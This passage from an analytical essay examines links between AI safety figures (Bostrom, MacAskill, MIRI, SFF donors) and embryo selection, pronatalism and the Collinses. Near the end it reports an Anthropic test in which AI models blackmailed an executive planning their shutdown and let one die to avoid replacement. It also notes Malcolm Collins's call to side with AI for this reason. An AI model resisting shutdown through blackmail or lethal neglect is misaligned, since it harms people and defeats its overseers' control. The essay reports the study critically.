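MIRI's *New Paper* (2013), a post announcing the preprint, explains that the institute was interested because iterated selection might be the only way, apart from brain emulation, to raise human intelligence enough to change the odds that safe AI would arrive before unsafe AI. But MIRI did not know whether it would raise or lower those odds. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up AI development more than safety work, because AI development is easier to divide among many people working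 at once. MIRI's leaders came to rely on enhancement only later.

### Biological enhancement in *Superintelligence*

Chapter 2 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers five routes to an intellect greater than any human's: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain implants, and better networks and organisations. Biological enhancement takes up about eight pages.

Bostrom dismisses selective breeding in a paragraph, arguing that a large eugenics programme would face "major political and moral hurdles" and take many generations, and that biotechnology would make it pointless long before it produced results. He then considers better nutrition, less lead in the environment, drugs, embryo selection and the synthesis of whole genomes. He uses his strongest moral language about iodine deficiency, calling it "an outrage" that the condition stunts intelligence in many poor regions when iodised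 salt costs a few cents per person a year.

Bostrom estimates the most that parents could gain by choosing the embryo with the best genetic score for intelligence. The middle column below, which is not from the book, shows how far above the average the best of several random draws from a bell curve is expected to be. It is in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the draws vary.

| Embryos to choose from | Expected lead of the best one | Bostrom's estimate of the IQ gain |
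|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Each gain is about 7.5 times the number beside it, so Bostrom's estimates imply that the genetic scores of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of about 7.5 IQ points. The returns diminish quickly, because a hundred times as many embryos does not give anything like a hundred times the lead. For five embryos the expected lead is 1.16, which would make the gain

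7.5 × 1.16 ≈ 8.7 points.

That is more than three times the 2.5 points in the 2019 *Cell* paper. Much of the difference comes from Bostrom assuming that geneticists know the effect of every common variant that matters. Real polygenic scores capture only part of those effects.

Iterated selection avoids the diminishing returns by selecting from new embryos in each round. Technicians would pick the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. Ten rounds might take a few years and could, in theory, add up to 130 IQ points. Bostrom thinks the resulting people could on average be as intelligent as the most intelligent person who has ever lived, or somewhat more intelligent.

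Even so, he expected genetic enhancement to be slow. He allowed five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten for many parents to adopt the technology, and 20 to 25 for the children to become productive. That totals 35 to 45 years, or 2049 to 2059 if counted from 2014. He thought AI would probably arrive first and that its ultimate potential was "vastly greater".

Most of this is forecasting, and its detached tone may be part of what unsettles critics. Bostrom predicts that if some countries adopted genetic selection successfully, others would have strong incentives to follow. He mentions that governments might select for obedience or cowardice "outside of the ruling clan". He doesn't condemn this, but the phrase doesn't read as a recommendation either. He calls Germany's refusal to allow anything resembling enhancement "understandable", given its history. Near the end of the chapter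 he suggests that smarter people might be better at foreseeing risks and designing safe AI, but he leaves the full strategic assessment for later in the book.

The eight-page passage has a modest role in Bostrom's argument. He uses it to show that there are several ways to reach superintelligence, so it could still arrive if one of them failed. He adds that even if ordinary people could never build a superintelligent machine, enhanced people might. The passage gives some support to the claim that superintelligence is coming, but the claim that it would be hard to control doesn't depend on it.

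An online reading group discussed these pages in October 2014 (*SRG 4*). One reader asked how efficiently money could speed up iterated embryo selection, since people clever enough to solve the problem of existential risk would be worth having. The same reader was "pretty sure" that nobody should divert any of the scarce money for AI risk to it, though this might change if the field had more funding. Another replied that smarter people could also have more dangerous ideas. A third warned that many other groups would denounce whoever funded embryo selection. Someone also asked, in response to the iodine passage, why effective altruists weren't promoting iodine charities, and another reader answered that the charity evaluator GiveWell was already considering one. These are only a handful of comments, but several raise objections that safety researchers make today.

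### MacAskill on stagnation

MacAskill approaches the subject through economics, in a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* about the danger that technological progress will stall. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world, and if they stay there, the number of researchers will eventually shrink.

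He thinks a long stall would be dangerous because humanity might get stuck at a stage where it can build terrible weapons but not good defences against them. He compares this to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who may be safer climbing on than staying put. Some invented numbers show how the danger accumulates. If the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, the chance of at least one is about 10 percent over a century and

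1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

over a thousand years.

MacAskill considers several ways out, including biotechnology and AI that automates research. He writes that cloning scientists with "Einstein-level research abilities", or using genetic engineering to make people better at research, could "compensate for having fewer people overall". Insider described this as a solution that he "offered". The book presents it as a possibility, and adds that regulation and strong social norms would probably prevent it, especially in the radical forms that would make much difference. MacAskill neither calls for removing those obstacles nor defends them, and he treats the idea mainly as a question of feasibility.

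Insider also reported that MacAskill declined to be interviewed and had never explicitly endorsed pronatalism. The latter is fair, but his views are closer to pronatalism than to its opposite. Elsewhere in the book he writes that raising children well is one way of contributing to the world, like giving to charity or doing useful work. He adds that nobody should scold people who choose not to have children and that governments should not restrict contraception or abortion. He mildly encourages having children and believes a shrinking population could be dangerous. His position has no genetic element, since he does not argue that some groups should have more children than others.

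MacAskill's book is also weaker evidence about the AI safety community than Bostrom's. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, not an AI researcher, and his argument about stagnation gives people in AI safety little reason to act on birth rates. If advanced AI arrives within a decade or two, it will either end the shortage of researchers or cause a disaster first, and the number of babies born this year won't matter much in either case.

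### The email and the apology

In January 2023, the argument shifted from Bostrom's published work to a message he had posted to the Extropians' mailing list as a student in 1996. The message was part of a discussion about blunt ways of speaking. As an example, he wrote that black people are "more stupid" than white people, and said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that most listeners would take it as an expression of hatred, and used a racial slur to spell out what they would hear.

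Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, with an apology, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He wrote that he "completely" repudiated the "disgusting" email, that it did not represent his views "then or now", and that he had apologised on the list within a day of sending it. He called unequal access to education, nutrition and health care deeply unfair, and said it sometimes led to differences in cognitive ability. He left the question of whether genes also contributed to differences between groups to people who knew more about it.

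This last remark drew the heaviest criticism. The email contained a slur and a claim that black people are less intelligent, and critics complained that Bostrom had withdrawn the slur but not the claim. They also doubted that the email had never represented his views, since he had written in it that he thought the claim was true. Others objected that he opened with the search through the archives, which made him sound like the victim, and that he listed charities he had supported.

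In the apology, Bostrom also wrote that he did not support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, and noted that bioethicists sometimes use it much more broadly, for instance to cover letting IVF patients screen their embryos. *You're probably a eugenicist*, the EA Forum essay that opens with the German couple, argued instead that avoiding the word is useless because opponents will apply it to any new name. It also argued that critics defend an easy position (nobody should murder or sterilise people because of their genes) and then act as if they had established harder ones, such as that nobody should study the genetics of desirable traits. These are different positions, but the distinction doesn't answer Bostrom's critics, whose main complaint was about race.

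The Centre for Effective Altruism issued a short statement within days. It said that effective altruism rests on the belief that all people count equally, and condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words".

Effective altruists argued about both the apology and the statement. Some, including people of colour in the movement, said that treating the intelligence of black people as an open question was itself degrading and would drive people away. Others thought the email was indefensible but that Bostrom was being honest when he declined to give an opinion on genetics, and they feared that the movement was asking him to claim a certainty he did not have. Others cared more about the movement's reputation than the science. That reputation had already suffered two months earlier from the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one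 of the movement's largest donors. Bostrom's position was therefore contested within the movement, but forum comments cannot show how many people took each side.

The University of Oxford condemned the views in the email and opened an inquiry. Bostrom later added the inquiry's conclusion, dated August 2023, to the web page where he had posted his apology. The investigators wrote, "we do not consider you to be a racist," and said they considered his apology sincere. The university did not publish a full report, so outsiders cannot see what evidence the investigators weighed.

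All of this is evidence of what Bostrom thought about race and how a movement treats one of its most prominent thinkers, but it has little to do with embryo selection.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024, fifteen months after the email became public.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | Bostrom founds the institute |
| 2020 | The Faculty of Philosophy, which houses the institute, stops it from hiring and raising money |
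| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes the email and the apology; the university opens an inquiry |
| August 2023 | The inquiry ends |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff |
| April 2024 | The institute closes |

The hiring freeze came more than two years before the email surfaced, so the email cannot have caused it. An institute barred from hiring and raising funds will shrink until it closes, unless the restrictions are lifted. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the faculty, and Bostrom told The Guardian that it had suffered "death by bureaucracy". In a final report, Anders Sandberg, a longtime researcher there, partly blamed the institute itself for not working hard enough at its relations with the faculty.

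The case for a connection is that the faculty made its final decision within a year of the scandal, when defending Bostrom would have been awkward for any administrator. FTX's collapse may have had a similar effect, given the institute's ties to effective altruism. However, no public document gives the email as a reason, and the inquiry had ended in Bostrom's favour before the faculty decided on the contracts. The account of an administrative conflict comes mostly from the institute's own people, who had an interest in telling it that way, but the date of the freeze supports it. The email may have ended the institute's last chance of a reprieve, but the institute was already in danger before the scandal.

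Bostrom left Oxford when the institute closed. The claim that the university shut down a centre of AI safety research because of its director's racism goes well beyond the evidence.

### From founders to field

Bostrom's ideas shaped AI safety. Researchers still use his concept of existential risk and his argument that a highly intelligent machine might pursue goals harmful to people. But the field has not kept all of his views. In the 2002 paper, he wrote that "getting superintelligence early is desirable", because it would help to reduce other dangers. Much of the field he helped to found now campaigns to delay or prohibit superintelligence. Its members who disagree with him on that central question had no need to adopt his view on a side issue that he himself played down.

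Later work from Bostrom's institute is consistent with this. In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher there, published *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks. Its table of the main risks includes nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI that is not aligned with human values, but not heredity or birth rates.

Current AI safety research would also continue unchanged if everything Bostrom and MacAskill wrote about genes and fertility were false. METR and Apollo Research, for example, would have the same AI systems to study. The exception is a small part of the field, where a line of thought runs from Shulman's work at MIRI to Yudkowsky and Soares's hopes for augmentation and to the Berkeley Genomics Project. Those hopes depend on the claim that biology can produce much cleverer people.

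Critics reasonably reply that founders don't only write papers, but also decide whom to hire, whom to praise and which questions seem worth asking. The Centre for the Governance of AI began inside Bostrom's institute, and MacAskill helped to build the organisations that steered many young people into AI safety careers. People who found Bostrom's apology intolerable were also more likely to leave than people who found it honest, so the field may have become more tolerant of such views by losing those who objected.

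If the AI safety community inherited anything from Bostrom and MacAskill on this subject, it was most plausibly the assumption, which both philosophers share, that intelligence is a resource humanity needs more of. Someone who holds this assumption will find embryo selection for IQ a natural idea, even without having read Bostrom on the subject, and LessWrong's enthusiasm for essays on superbabies is what one would expect if the assumption had spread there. But it is also common among economists, university admissions officers and parents, so the AI safety community need not have got it from Bostrom or MacAskill.

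A survey could test this version of the critics' argument by checking whether researchers who entered AI safety through effective altruism or the rationalist community approve of enhancement more than similar colleagues from ordinary computer science departments. If they don't, the founders' influence on views about enhancement has probably faded.

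## Malcolm and Simone Collins and effective altruism

Malcolm and Simone Collins, an American couple and the best-known secular pronatalists, campaign for higher birth rates, which neither Bostrom nor MacAskill did. In 2022 the couple hoped to lead a large part of effective altruism. The Conversation's *Pronatalism is the latest Silicon Valley trend* describes their "hyperrational, data-driven approach" to genetic selection, baby names and parenting, and cites them as evidence of strong ties between pronatalism and effective altruism.

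Neither Malcolm nor Simone Collins made a career in AI safety. Malcolm studied neuroscience and business before going into venture capital and private equity. According to MDWiki's *Simone and Malcolm Collins*, the couple manage a wholesale travel agency, have written five advice books and founded Pronatalist.org, a nonprofit that promotes high birth rates. They also run an education project, the Collins Institute, and were early backers of Bootstrap Bio. Malcolm calls himself "a long-time EA" on his EA Forum profile, but it lists no job at an effective altruist organisation.

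### A prediction after FTX

Insider profiled the couple in November 2022, as FTX was collapsing. On 12 November Simone Collins texted the reporter that their faction was "now 100X more likely to become a real, dominant faction in the EA space". She described the faction as more conservative, pronatalist, concerned with building a lasting civilisation, and likely to fund itself. The last point probably explains her optimism, because effective altruists who had relied on FTX had just lost that funding.

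Insider also reported the couple's plan for their descendants. If each has at least eight children for 11 generations, the family will outnumber everyone alive today. The arithmetic is right, since

8¹¹ ≈ 8.6 billion,

but it assumes that nobody ever leaves. The couple themselves mention an estimate by Scott Alexander that about 80 percent of children in Quiverfull families, an ultra-religious American movement, abandon their parents' way of life. At that rate only 1.6 of every eight children would carry on the plan, and the eleventh generation would number

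1.6¹¹ ≈ 176 people.

The Collinses answer that defection should fall over time, because the children who stay will pass on whatever inclined them to stay. But even if half of each generation stayed, the total would be about four million. One effective altruist thought the plan was obviously a joke, but the Collinses used the same calculation in their own essay to argue that a few committed families could solve the problem of low fertility.

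### The case they put to effective altruists

In that 2022 essay, *Demographic Collapse*, they tried to persuade EA Forum members that birth rates should be one of the movement's causes. They wrote it with a forum member who uses the name hath.

The Collinses begin with how quickly populations can shrink. If every generation of South Korean women averaged 0.7 children each, 100 Koreans would have 35 children, about 12 grandchildren and about four great-grandchildren. The Collinses acknowledge that extending any trend indefinitely makes it look like a crisis.

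They also explain how a shrinking population could break public finances. Suppose a city spends half its budget on pensions and debt, which it can't easily cut. If tax revenue falls by 30 percent, the money left for everything else falls from 50 to 20 percent of the original budget, a drop of 60 percent. They use Detroit as an example, while noting that it lost people because its industry declined, not because of low birth rates.

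The Collinses' argument to effective altruists in particular is genetic. They cite research suggesting that genes account for about 40 percent of the variation in political affiliation and 30 to 50 percent of the variation in prosocial behaviour. They argue that if the kind of people who become effective altruists have few children, such people will become rarer with every generation. Malcolm's profile lists preserving "the EA sociological profile" as one of his main passions.

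This argument depends on effective altruists having few children because of inherited traits, and the evidence for that is thin. The couple put the movement's birth rate at 0.7 or a little lower, based on "anecdotal experience". The LessWrong censuses found few parents among rationalists, but they cannot show whether genes contributed. The Collinses also concede that people might leave large families by pure chance, in which case their departure would not remove any particular trait from the next generation.

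Embryo selection is a small part of the essay. The couple mention that wider use of IVF would make it easier to screen embryos by polygenic scores, which they suggest might be good for the world. They have much higher hopes for artificial wombs and for new cultures that celebrate large families. They think government intervention is unlikely to work.

### How effective altruists answered

The essay's vote total was −38, according to a later commenter. The most detailed objection was moral. Its author disliked what sounded like genetic determinism and a preference for elite Western families, and thought both conflicted with giving equal weight to everyone's interests. Simone Collins replied that the couple wanted to keep cultures and ethnic groups from dying out, not to ensure that "the right" people had children. She also explained the prediction about FTX, saying that effective altruists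 now had a chance to refocus on "genuinely impactful issues" instead of "virtue signaling".

One reader doubted the Collinses' suggestion that accepting gay people lowers a society's birth rate, and thought rising living standards explained both greater acceptance and lower birth rates. Another accused them of ignoring voluntary immigration. Malcolm responded that immigration can't rescue rich countries forever, because birth rates also fall in the countries that migrants leave.

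The commenter who recorded the −38 votes defended the couple, arguing that saying a country needs more births is so close to saying it should force women to have them that readers assume the writer means both. The Collinses did not call for coercion, and they presented it as a danger to avoid. This is a fair defence against the charge of supporting coercion, but it doesn't strengthen their genetic argument.

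The member who posted the Insider article for discussion on the EA Forum wanted "nothing to do with a faction of people focused on genetic improvement" and Western birth rates, and asked whether MacAskill or the movement could publicly dissociate themselves from it. They also worried that such a faction could gain influence quietly, by paying for research on fertility or describing population growth in the language of longtermism.

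But two members defended discussing the ideas. One said it would be "a really bad outcome" if effective altruists could not explore the questions pronatalists raise or find their arguments compelling. The original poster compared this to being asked to debate flat-earthers before warning that they wanted to take over. The defender replied that everyone already agrees the earth is round, whereas pronatalism covers many views, some racist and some not.

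Pronatalists also joined the discussion, and not all of them supported the Collinses. One "strongly" endorsed pronatalism and wanted to reduce existential risk partly to protect their own family, but did not fear for Western civilisation and doubted that encouraging births was an especially effective way to help the future. Another, a parent who wanted more children, thought many people have fewer than they would like and that this was worth working on. They also called the eight-child plan "ridiculous" and said effective altruists should keep ignoring reasoning of that quality.

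A regular listener to the Collinses' podcast later described turning against pronatalism for a reason peculiar to effective altruism. The listener reasoned that because most people eat meat, each extra person could cause many years of animal suffering on farms. The listener did not object to people having children and raising them to care about animals, but thought a campaign for higher birth rates might do more harm than good.

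### Scott Alexander's reply to the worry

One forum member recommended Alexander's *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, from August 2022, as a good rebuttal. In it, Alexander calls the idea that low birth rates could drive humanity extinct "100% false". He cites projections that the world's population will keep growing for most of the century and then take centuries to fall below its current level. China's population might fall from 1.4 billion to 800 million by 2100, which would still be far more than in the early 1900s, when Westerners feared it would overrun them.

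Alexander takes the milder worries more seriously. An ageing country must either support more retirees or make people retire later. He points out, though, that this is a shortage of workers, which is odd to fear while also fearing that AI will put everyone out of work. On innovation, he guesses that scientific progress might slow to a tenth of its current rate by 2100 anyway, because the easy discoveries are gone. A 30 percent fall in population would then reduce it from 10 percent of the current rate to 7 percent.

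His main argument is that "2100 is not a real year". He expects AI, or failing that, genetic engineering for intelligence, to transform the world before then, and puts the chance that neither does at 5 to 10 percent. He therefore compares worrying about birth rates in 2100 to worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

Critics of the rationalists can also find support in the essay. Alexander rejects the urgency of pronatalism but accepts one of its more controversial premises, that educated people having fewer children lowers average genetic intelligence. He cites an Icelandic estimate of a decline of 0.3 IQ points per decade, or roughly 2.5 points by 2100. He looks forward to genetic enhancement, which he thinks will make this decline irrelevant, and jokes that a civilisation without "superbabies" by then would deserve its fate. An AI safety advocate who dismisses the Collinses may still be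 sympathetic to embryo selection.

### What became of the faction

The couple did not become a dominant faction. Several months after the Insider report, a reader wrote in the forum discussion that the prediction did not seem to have come true. Malcolm had stopped after four comments and Simone after eight, and their forum scores were 6 and −21. These scores only measure popularity with people who vote on the forum, but a faction that was taking over the movement would presumably have scored higher.

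The best evidence on the other side is funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is known for funding work on existential risk, recommended $482,000 for Pronatalist.org in late 2022. The couple say the fund later rejected their application for an AI project.

Other effective altruists continued to discuss population without them. After hearing the couple on Clearer Thinking, one forum member asked in *Is there a case for pronatalism as an effective cause area* whether their claims were sound and how the problem ranked against others. A longtermist analysis on the forum concluded that population growth was not a top cause, because factors other than birth rates will probably determine how many people live in the long run. A reviewer there was much more enthusiastic and urged everyone to buy *After the Spike*, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso's book on why depopulation would be bad. Concern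 about falling birth rates is respectable within effective altruism, but that does not make the Collinses its leaders.

By 2026 the couple spoke of effective altruists as a group separate from themselves. In *Understanding The Morality of the Elite Technocrat*, an episode of their podcast Based Camp, they describe the left's intellectual elite as "almost entirely the EA community". They promote "hard" effective altruism as a pragmatic alternative to the existing movement, which they accuse of doing good for show. Their promotion of a rival suggests that they do not dominate effective altruism.

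The Collinses had found a more receptive audience among pronatalists and conservatives. They spoke at the Natal Conference, a gathering on low birth rates, in Austin in 2023. Simone ran for the Pennsylvania House of Representatives as a Republican in 2024 and lost. In April 2025 the New York Times reported that the couple had sent the White House draft executive orders, including one that would award a medal to mothers of six or more children. They were returning to a strategy they had largely given up, having told effective altruists that policy was unlikely to raise birth rates. Malcolm likewise argued in *Reversing the Fertility Collapse* that governments can't buy fertility and that new and strengthened religions are "the only realistic solution".

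The anti-extremism group HOPE not hate went undercover among pronatalists in 2023. Its report, *Breed or Die*, says the couple had developed links with far-right activists. Malcolm says on the podcast that people in far-right circles consider the couple fairly centrist. Either way, these links developed outside effective altruism and are poor evidence about people who work on AI safety.

Some people combine conservative politics, concern about AI and approval of enhancement. One speaker at a National Conservatism conference has been trying to interest American conservatives in AI risk. The speaker wrote on the EA Forum that gradual genetic selection to make people healthier or smarter was "fine with me", but that replacing humanity with superintelligent AI was not. The Collinses hold almost the opposite position on AI.

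### Their views on AI

In 2022 the couple agreed with safety researchers about the stakes of AI, telling effective altruists that "if we don't solve the AI alignment problem, demographic collapse will not matter". They also called AI the biggest uncertainty in their forecast. In *Malcolm Collins's Shortform* on LessWrong, Malcolm wrote that falling birth rates were probably a big deal "assuming we solve AI alignment". A reader replied that long-term problems are mostly irrelevant if advanced AI arrives soon.

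The couple replied that this objection proves too much. Simone told a critic on the EA Forum that one could dismiss almost any problem, including climate change, by saying that AI will fix it. She has a point about people who are merely hoping for a rescue, but an AI catastrophe would also make the birth rate irrelevant, just as it would MacAskill's worry about stagnation.

By late 2025 the Collinses had moved much further from the field. In an episode of Based Camp, they discussed an Anthropic experiment that gave AI models control of a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the models down and was having an affair. Five leading models blackmailed the executive in 79 to 96 percent of the tests. In a more extreme scenario, many models let an executive die to avoid being replaced.

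Malcolm took these results seriously and complained that other commentators had understated them. Many safety researchers would agree with him on this, but they see such behaviour as a reason to strengthen safeguards or to stop building more powerful systems. Malcolm concluded that people should ally themselves with AI because it turns on those who threaten it, and he urged Alexander to join the "pro AI side".

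Malcolm also rejected Yudkowsky's view that an AI's motives could be completely alien. He thinks that AI systems reason much as people do, and that a system which attacks someone trying to shut it down is behaving in "an incredibly human" way. If he is right, people may be able to predict AI behaviour from human behaviour, but that would not make AI safe, because humans deceive and kill when they feel threatened. He spent part of the episode insulting Yudkowsky's intelligence and education.

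Their approach to building AI also differs from the field's. The couple were developing autonomous AI characters that would have their own interests, browse the internet and take jobs. According to Malcolm, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked about safety precautions, he answered that he would take them only if he got the grant, because he wanted to release the product quickly. In their 2026 episode *Did Woke 2.0 Already Fail?*, the couple call the anti-AI movement "Woke 3.0". They do not represent the organisations campaigning to halt superintelligence or the researchers who test safety precautions.

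Simone Collins said that Anthropic's team had been the most responsive to people she and Malcolm knew who were working on AI ethics. But she called AI safety researchers and effective altruists insular. She recalled a dinner in New York where a guest who ran a community for women working in AI had never heard of alignment, and the alignment researchers there had never heard of her.

### Having children before advanced AI

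Expecting dangerous AI soon makes national birth rates seem less important, but it does not settle whether to have a child.

Amanda Askell is a philosopher who shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models and earlier worked on AI safety techniques at OpenAI. On their podcast, the Collinses read out her reply to Elon Musk's claim that childless people lack a stake in the future. She wrote that she wanted children but already felt a strong stake because she cared about people thriving, "even if they're not related to me". In another post, she joked that wanting "post singularity kids in two to three years" was now an acceptable thing to write on a San Francisco dating profile. The joke assumes readers who expect AI to change the world very soon and still hope to have children afterwards.

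Askell has also criticised pronatalists. She found it "bizarre" that people who are otherwise optimistic about technology respond to falling fertility by proposing a return to the 1950s instead of discussing artificial wombs, longer fertile lifespans or help from AI with childcare. The Collinses objected, correctly, that they promote several of these themselves. But Askell presents these technologies as ways to help people have children, and nothing in the posts the Collinses read out suggests that she shares their fear of losing particular cultures or traits.

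Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter about AI and its dangers, comes closer to pronatalism. In *Fertility Roundup 2*, he treats low fertility as a serious problem and agrees with the economist David Friedman that pessimism about the future is a neglected cause of it. Fear of AI is the newest source of that pessimism, so people who warn about AI could be discouraging some readers from having children.

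Mowshowitz has tried to prevent this. In a 2023 essay advising people worried about AI, he wrote that having children still makes sense, because they make the world better even if it then ends, and because he would rather exist briefly than never exist. He allowed that the answer might be different for a very small number of people unusually well placed to work on the problem, but told his readers that they were not among them.

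## Jaan Tallinn's grants to pronatalist and enhancement projects

The $482,000 for the Collinses' Pronatalist.org came from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and one of the largest donors to AI safety. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, invested early in DeepMind and Anthropic, and gives away tens of millions of dollars a year, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF has since recommended funding for a company trying to grow human eggs from stem cells, and in 2026 it opened a funding round for human enhancement.

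Grants are evidence of a donor's commitment, but those from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) are harder to interpret than personal donations because Tallinn lets other people choose most of them.

### How an application becomes a grant

Organisations apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) themselves. Most first receive a "speculation grant", early money from people whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has chosen. The grant guarantees them a place in the main evaluation, according to SFF's 2026 call for applications.

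A panel of "recommenders" then reviews the applications. SFF and the donor draw up the list of candidates for the panel, and its members change from round to round. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. The curve usually slopes downward, because the first $100,000 might pay for a project's only researcher and the fifth $100,000 for a nicer office. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar. Software combines the two sets of curves to calculate how much each applicant should get.

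Under SFF's system, a controversial project can get funding with only one recommender's support. Suppose, for example, that Tallinn entrusts two recommenders with $1 million each. One thinks a project is the best possible use of the first $500,000, and the other thinks it is worthless. A vote would end in a tie, but under SFF's system the project gets $500,000, all from the first recommender's share. SFF deliberately funds projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and it warns that its lists do not represent the panel's average opinion.

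Tallinn still decides how far to trust each recommender, and he can adjust the final amounts and fund projects that the panel passed over. He could therefore have stopped any of these grants, but a particular grant may reflect one recommender's enthusiasm more than his own.

### Pronatalist.org in 2022

Six people evaluated applications in the second half of 2022, and three of them, Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant, agreed to make their names public. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists 28 grants that add up to $9.549 million. Pronatalist.org's share was

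482,000 / 9,549,000 ≈ 5.0 percent.

The Collinses' grant was the sixth-largest in the round. The largest, $2.179 million, went to the Alignment Research Center, but the Fund for Alignment Research got $524,000, only slightly more than the Collinses.

The share is smaller over the whole year. The $482,000 is 2.7 percent of the roughly $18.06 million distributed in the two rounds of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

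SFF lists the purpose only as general support, so it is unclear whether the recommenders wanted to fund campaigning, research or something else. Recommenders can publicly disendorse a grant they strongly object to. None of the six did so in this round, though that doesn't prove they all approved.

The same list includes $345,000 for Whylome, Inc., also for general support. The company's name suggests that it works in genomics. Its grant and Pronatalist.org's together make up 8.7 percent of the round, though Whylome's is relevant here only if its work involved genetic enhancement.

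### What Ovelle Bio does

In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, which is working on in vitro gametogenesis, or making eggs or sperm from ordinary cells in a laboratory. According to the Foresight Institute's profile *Travis Potter*, Potter, one of the founders, started the company after he and his wife had trouble conceiving their second child. He teamed up with Merrick Pierson Smela, a scientist from George Church's laboratory at Harvard. Smela, now Ovelle's chief scientific officer, is quoted in the Wyss Institute's *Recapitulating egg and sperm development in the dish* as hoping to "solve infertility by growing healthy eggs and sperm for people who need them". Church, who spoke by video at the first Reproductive Frontiers Summit, is a scientific adviser to the company.

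*What makes a good egg*, an essay from Ovelle, describes how the company uses regulatory factors to push cells directly through the necessary stages instead of recreating the slow development of an ovary. Ovelle says this takes weeks, or sometimes days, while other methods take months. Technicians would then run several tests, including sequencing the original stem cells to find harmful mutations and later taking a few cells from each embryo to check its chromosomes. More than 30 percent of natural eggs have the wrong number of chromosomes, so Ovelle thinks its eggs could eventually be safer than natural ones.

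All of this is fertility treatment and disease prevention, not enhancement. But the same technology could make selection for intelligence more powerful. IVF is limited by the number of eggs doctors can collect, and growing eggs in bulk in a laboratory would let parents choose among many more embryos. Even on Bostrom's optimistic assumptions, going from ten embryos to a hundred would add only about seven IQ points to the expected gain.

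Repeated selection could achieve much more. In *Meiosis is all you need*, Metacelsus proposed a way to do it without making embryos at each step. The method relies on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, each with half the usual set of chromosomes. A laboratory would trigger meiosis in ordinary cell lines, let the resulting cells multiply, sequence them, fuse the best ones into new cells with a full set of chromosomes, and repeat the process. The method still lacked a way to trigger meiosis, but Metacelsus thought it might be easier than growing usable eggs and invited philanthropists to fund it.

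According to Potter's profile, Ovelle's technology builds on Smela's research on triggering meiosis in stem cells. Progress at Ovelle could therefore help people who want to select for intelligence, even if the company never tries to do so itself. SFF has not published its reasons for the grant. An infertility treatment hardly affects whether humanity survives advanced AI, so the recommenders who backed Ovelle were probably thinking of these more ambitious uses. They may also have considered helping people have children part of the "flourishing" in SFF's name.

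### Who backed Ovelle

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, six on a Main Track and three each on tracks about freedom and fairness. The Survival and Flourishing Fund shows where Ovelle's money came from:

| Source | Amount for Ovelle Bio |
|---|---|
| Main Track recommenders | $559,000 |
| Freedom Track recommenders | $0 |
| Fairness Track recommenders | $0 |
| "Synthetic mean", a simulated recommender that averages all twelve | $108,000 |

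Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were both on the Main Track, along with Nathan Labenz, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two people who remain anonymous. Soares seems a likely supporter of Ovelle because he has publicly called augmenting human intelligence the most promising thing to try after a halt to AI. But SFF does not reveal which of the six supported it.

One person could have supplied the whole $559,000. The Main Track recommenders directed $14.97 million, or about $2.5 million each on average, so a single enthusiast would have needed to spend 22 percent of an average share on Ovelle. If exactly one of the six backed the grant and each was equally likely to be that person, the chance that it was Bourgon or Soares would be 2/6, or 33 percent. With two backers, the chance that at least one came from MIRI would be

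1 − (4/6 × 3/5) = 60 percent.

Soares's published views raise these figures. Bourgon's are less informative, because he has mentioned enhancement mainly when describing other people's ideas. Either man could settle the question by publishing his own inputs, which SFF allows recommenders to do. Even if both supported Ovelle, they were advising Tallinn on how to spend his money, so the grant would not be evidence of MIRI's budget or official policy.

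Ovelle also had supporters besides the recommenders. Before the recommenders had finished, it received a speculation grant of $305,000, the fifth largest in the round, which SFF later counted towards the $667,000. SFF does not publish whether Ovelle applied on its own initiative or someone at SFF encouraged it to.

The grant also met unusual resistance. SFF marks a recommendation with one asterisk if one recommender publicly disendorses it, and with two if two or more do. Of the 88 recommendations in 2025, Ovelle's was the only one with two asterisks, and just one other had any. At least two of the twelve recommenders therefore disendorsed the grant, but SFF gives neither their names nor their reasons. They may have objected to genetic selection, doubted the science, or disliked giving charitable money to a company. Critics who cite the grant as a sign of what the field believes should also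 mention this opposition.

Ovelle's share of the total was

0.667 / 34.92 ≈ 1.9 percent.

Most of the rest went to AI. Two biosecurity projects, SecureBio and SecureDNA, together got $2.25 million, more than three times as much as Ovelle. Ovelle's $667,000 was still the eighteenth-largest recommendation, ahead of METR's $548,000. Most of METR's sum also depended on matching donations from other people, while none of Ovelle's did.

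The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates how the same recommenders would have spent an extra $5 million or $15 million. METR would have received $1.21 million of the $15 million. Ovelle is not on the list, which leaves out amounts that were both below $100,000 and below a tenth of what the organisation had asked for. The recommenders who liked Ovelle apparently thought it had about enough money, but saw room for much more spending on METR.

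### The 2026 round for human self-enhancement

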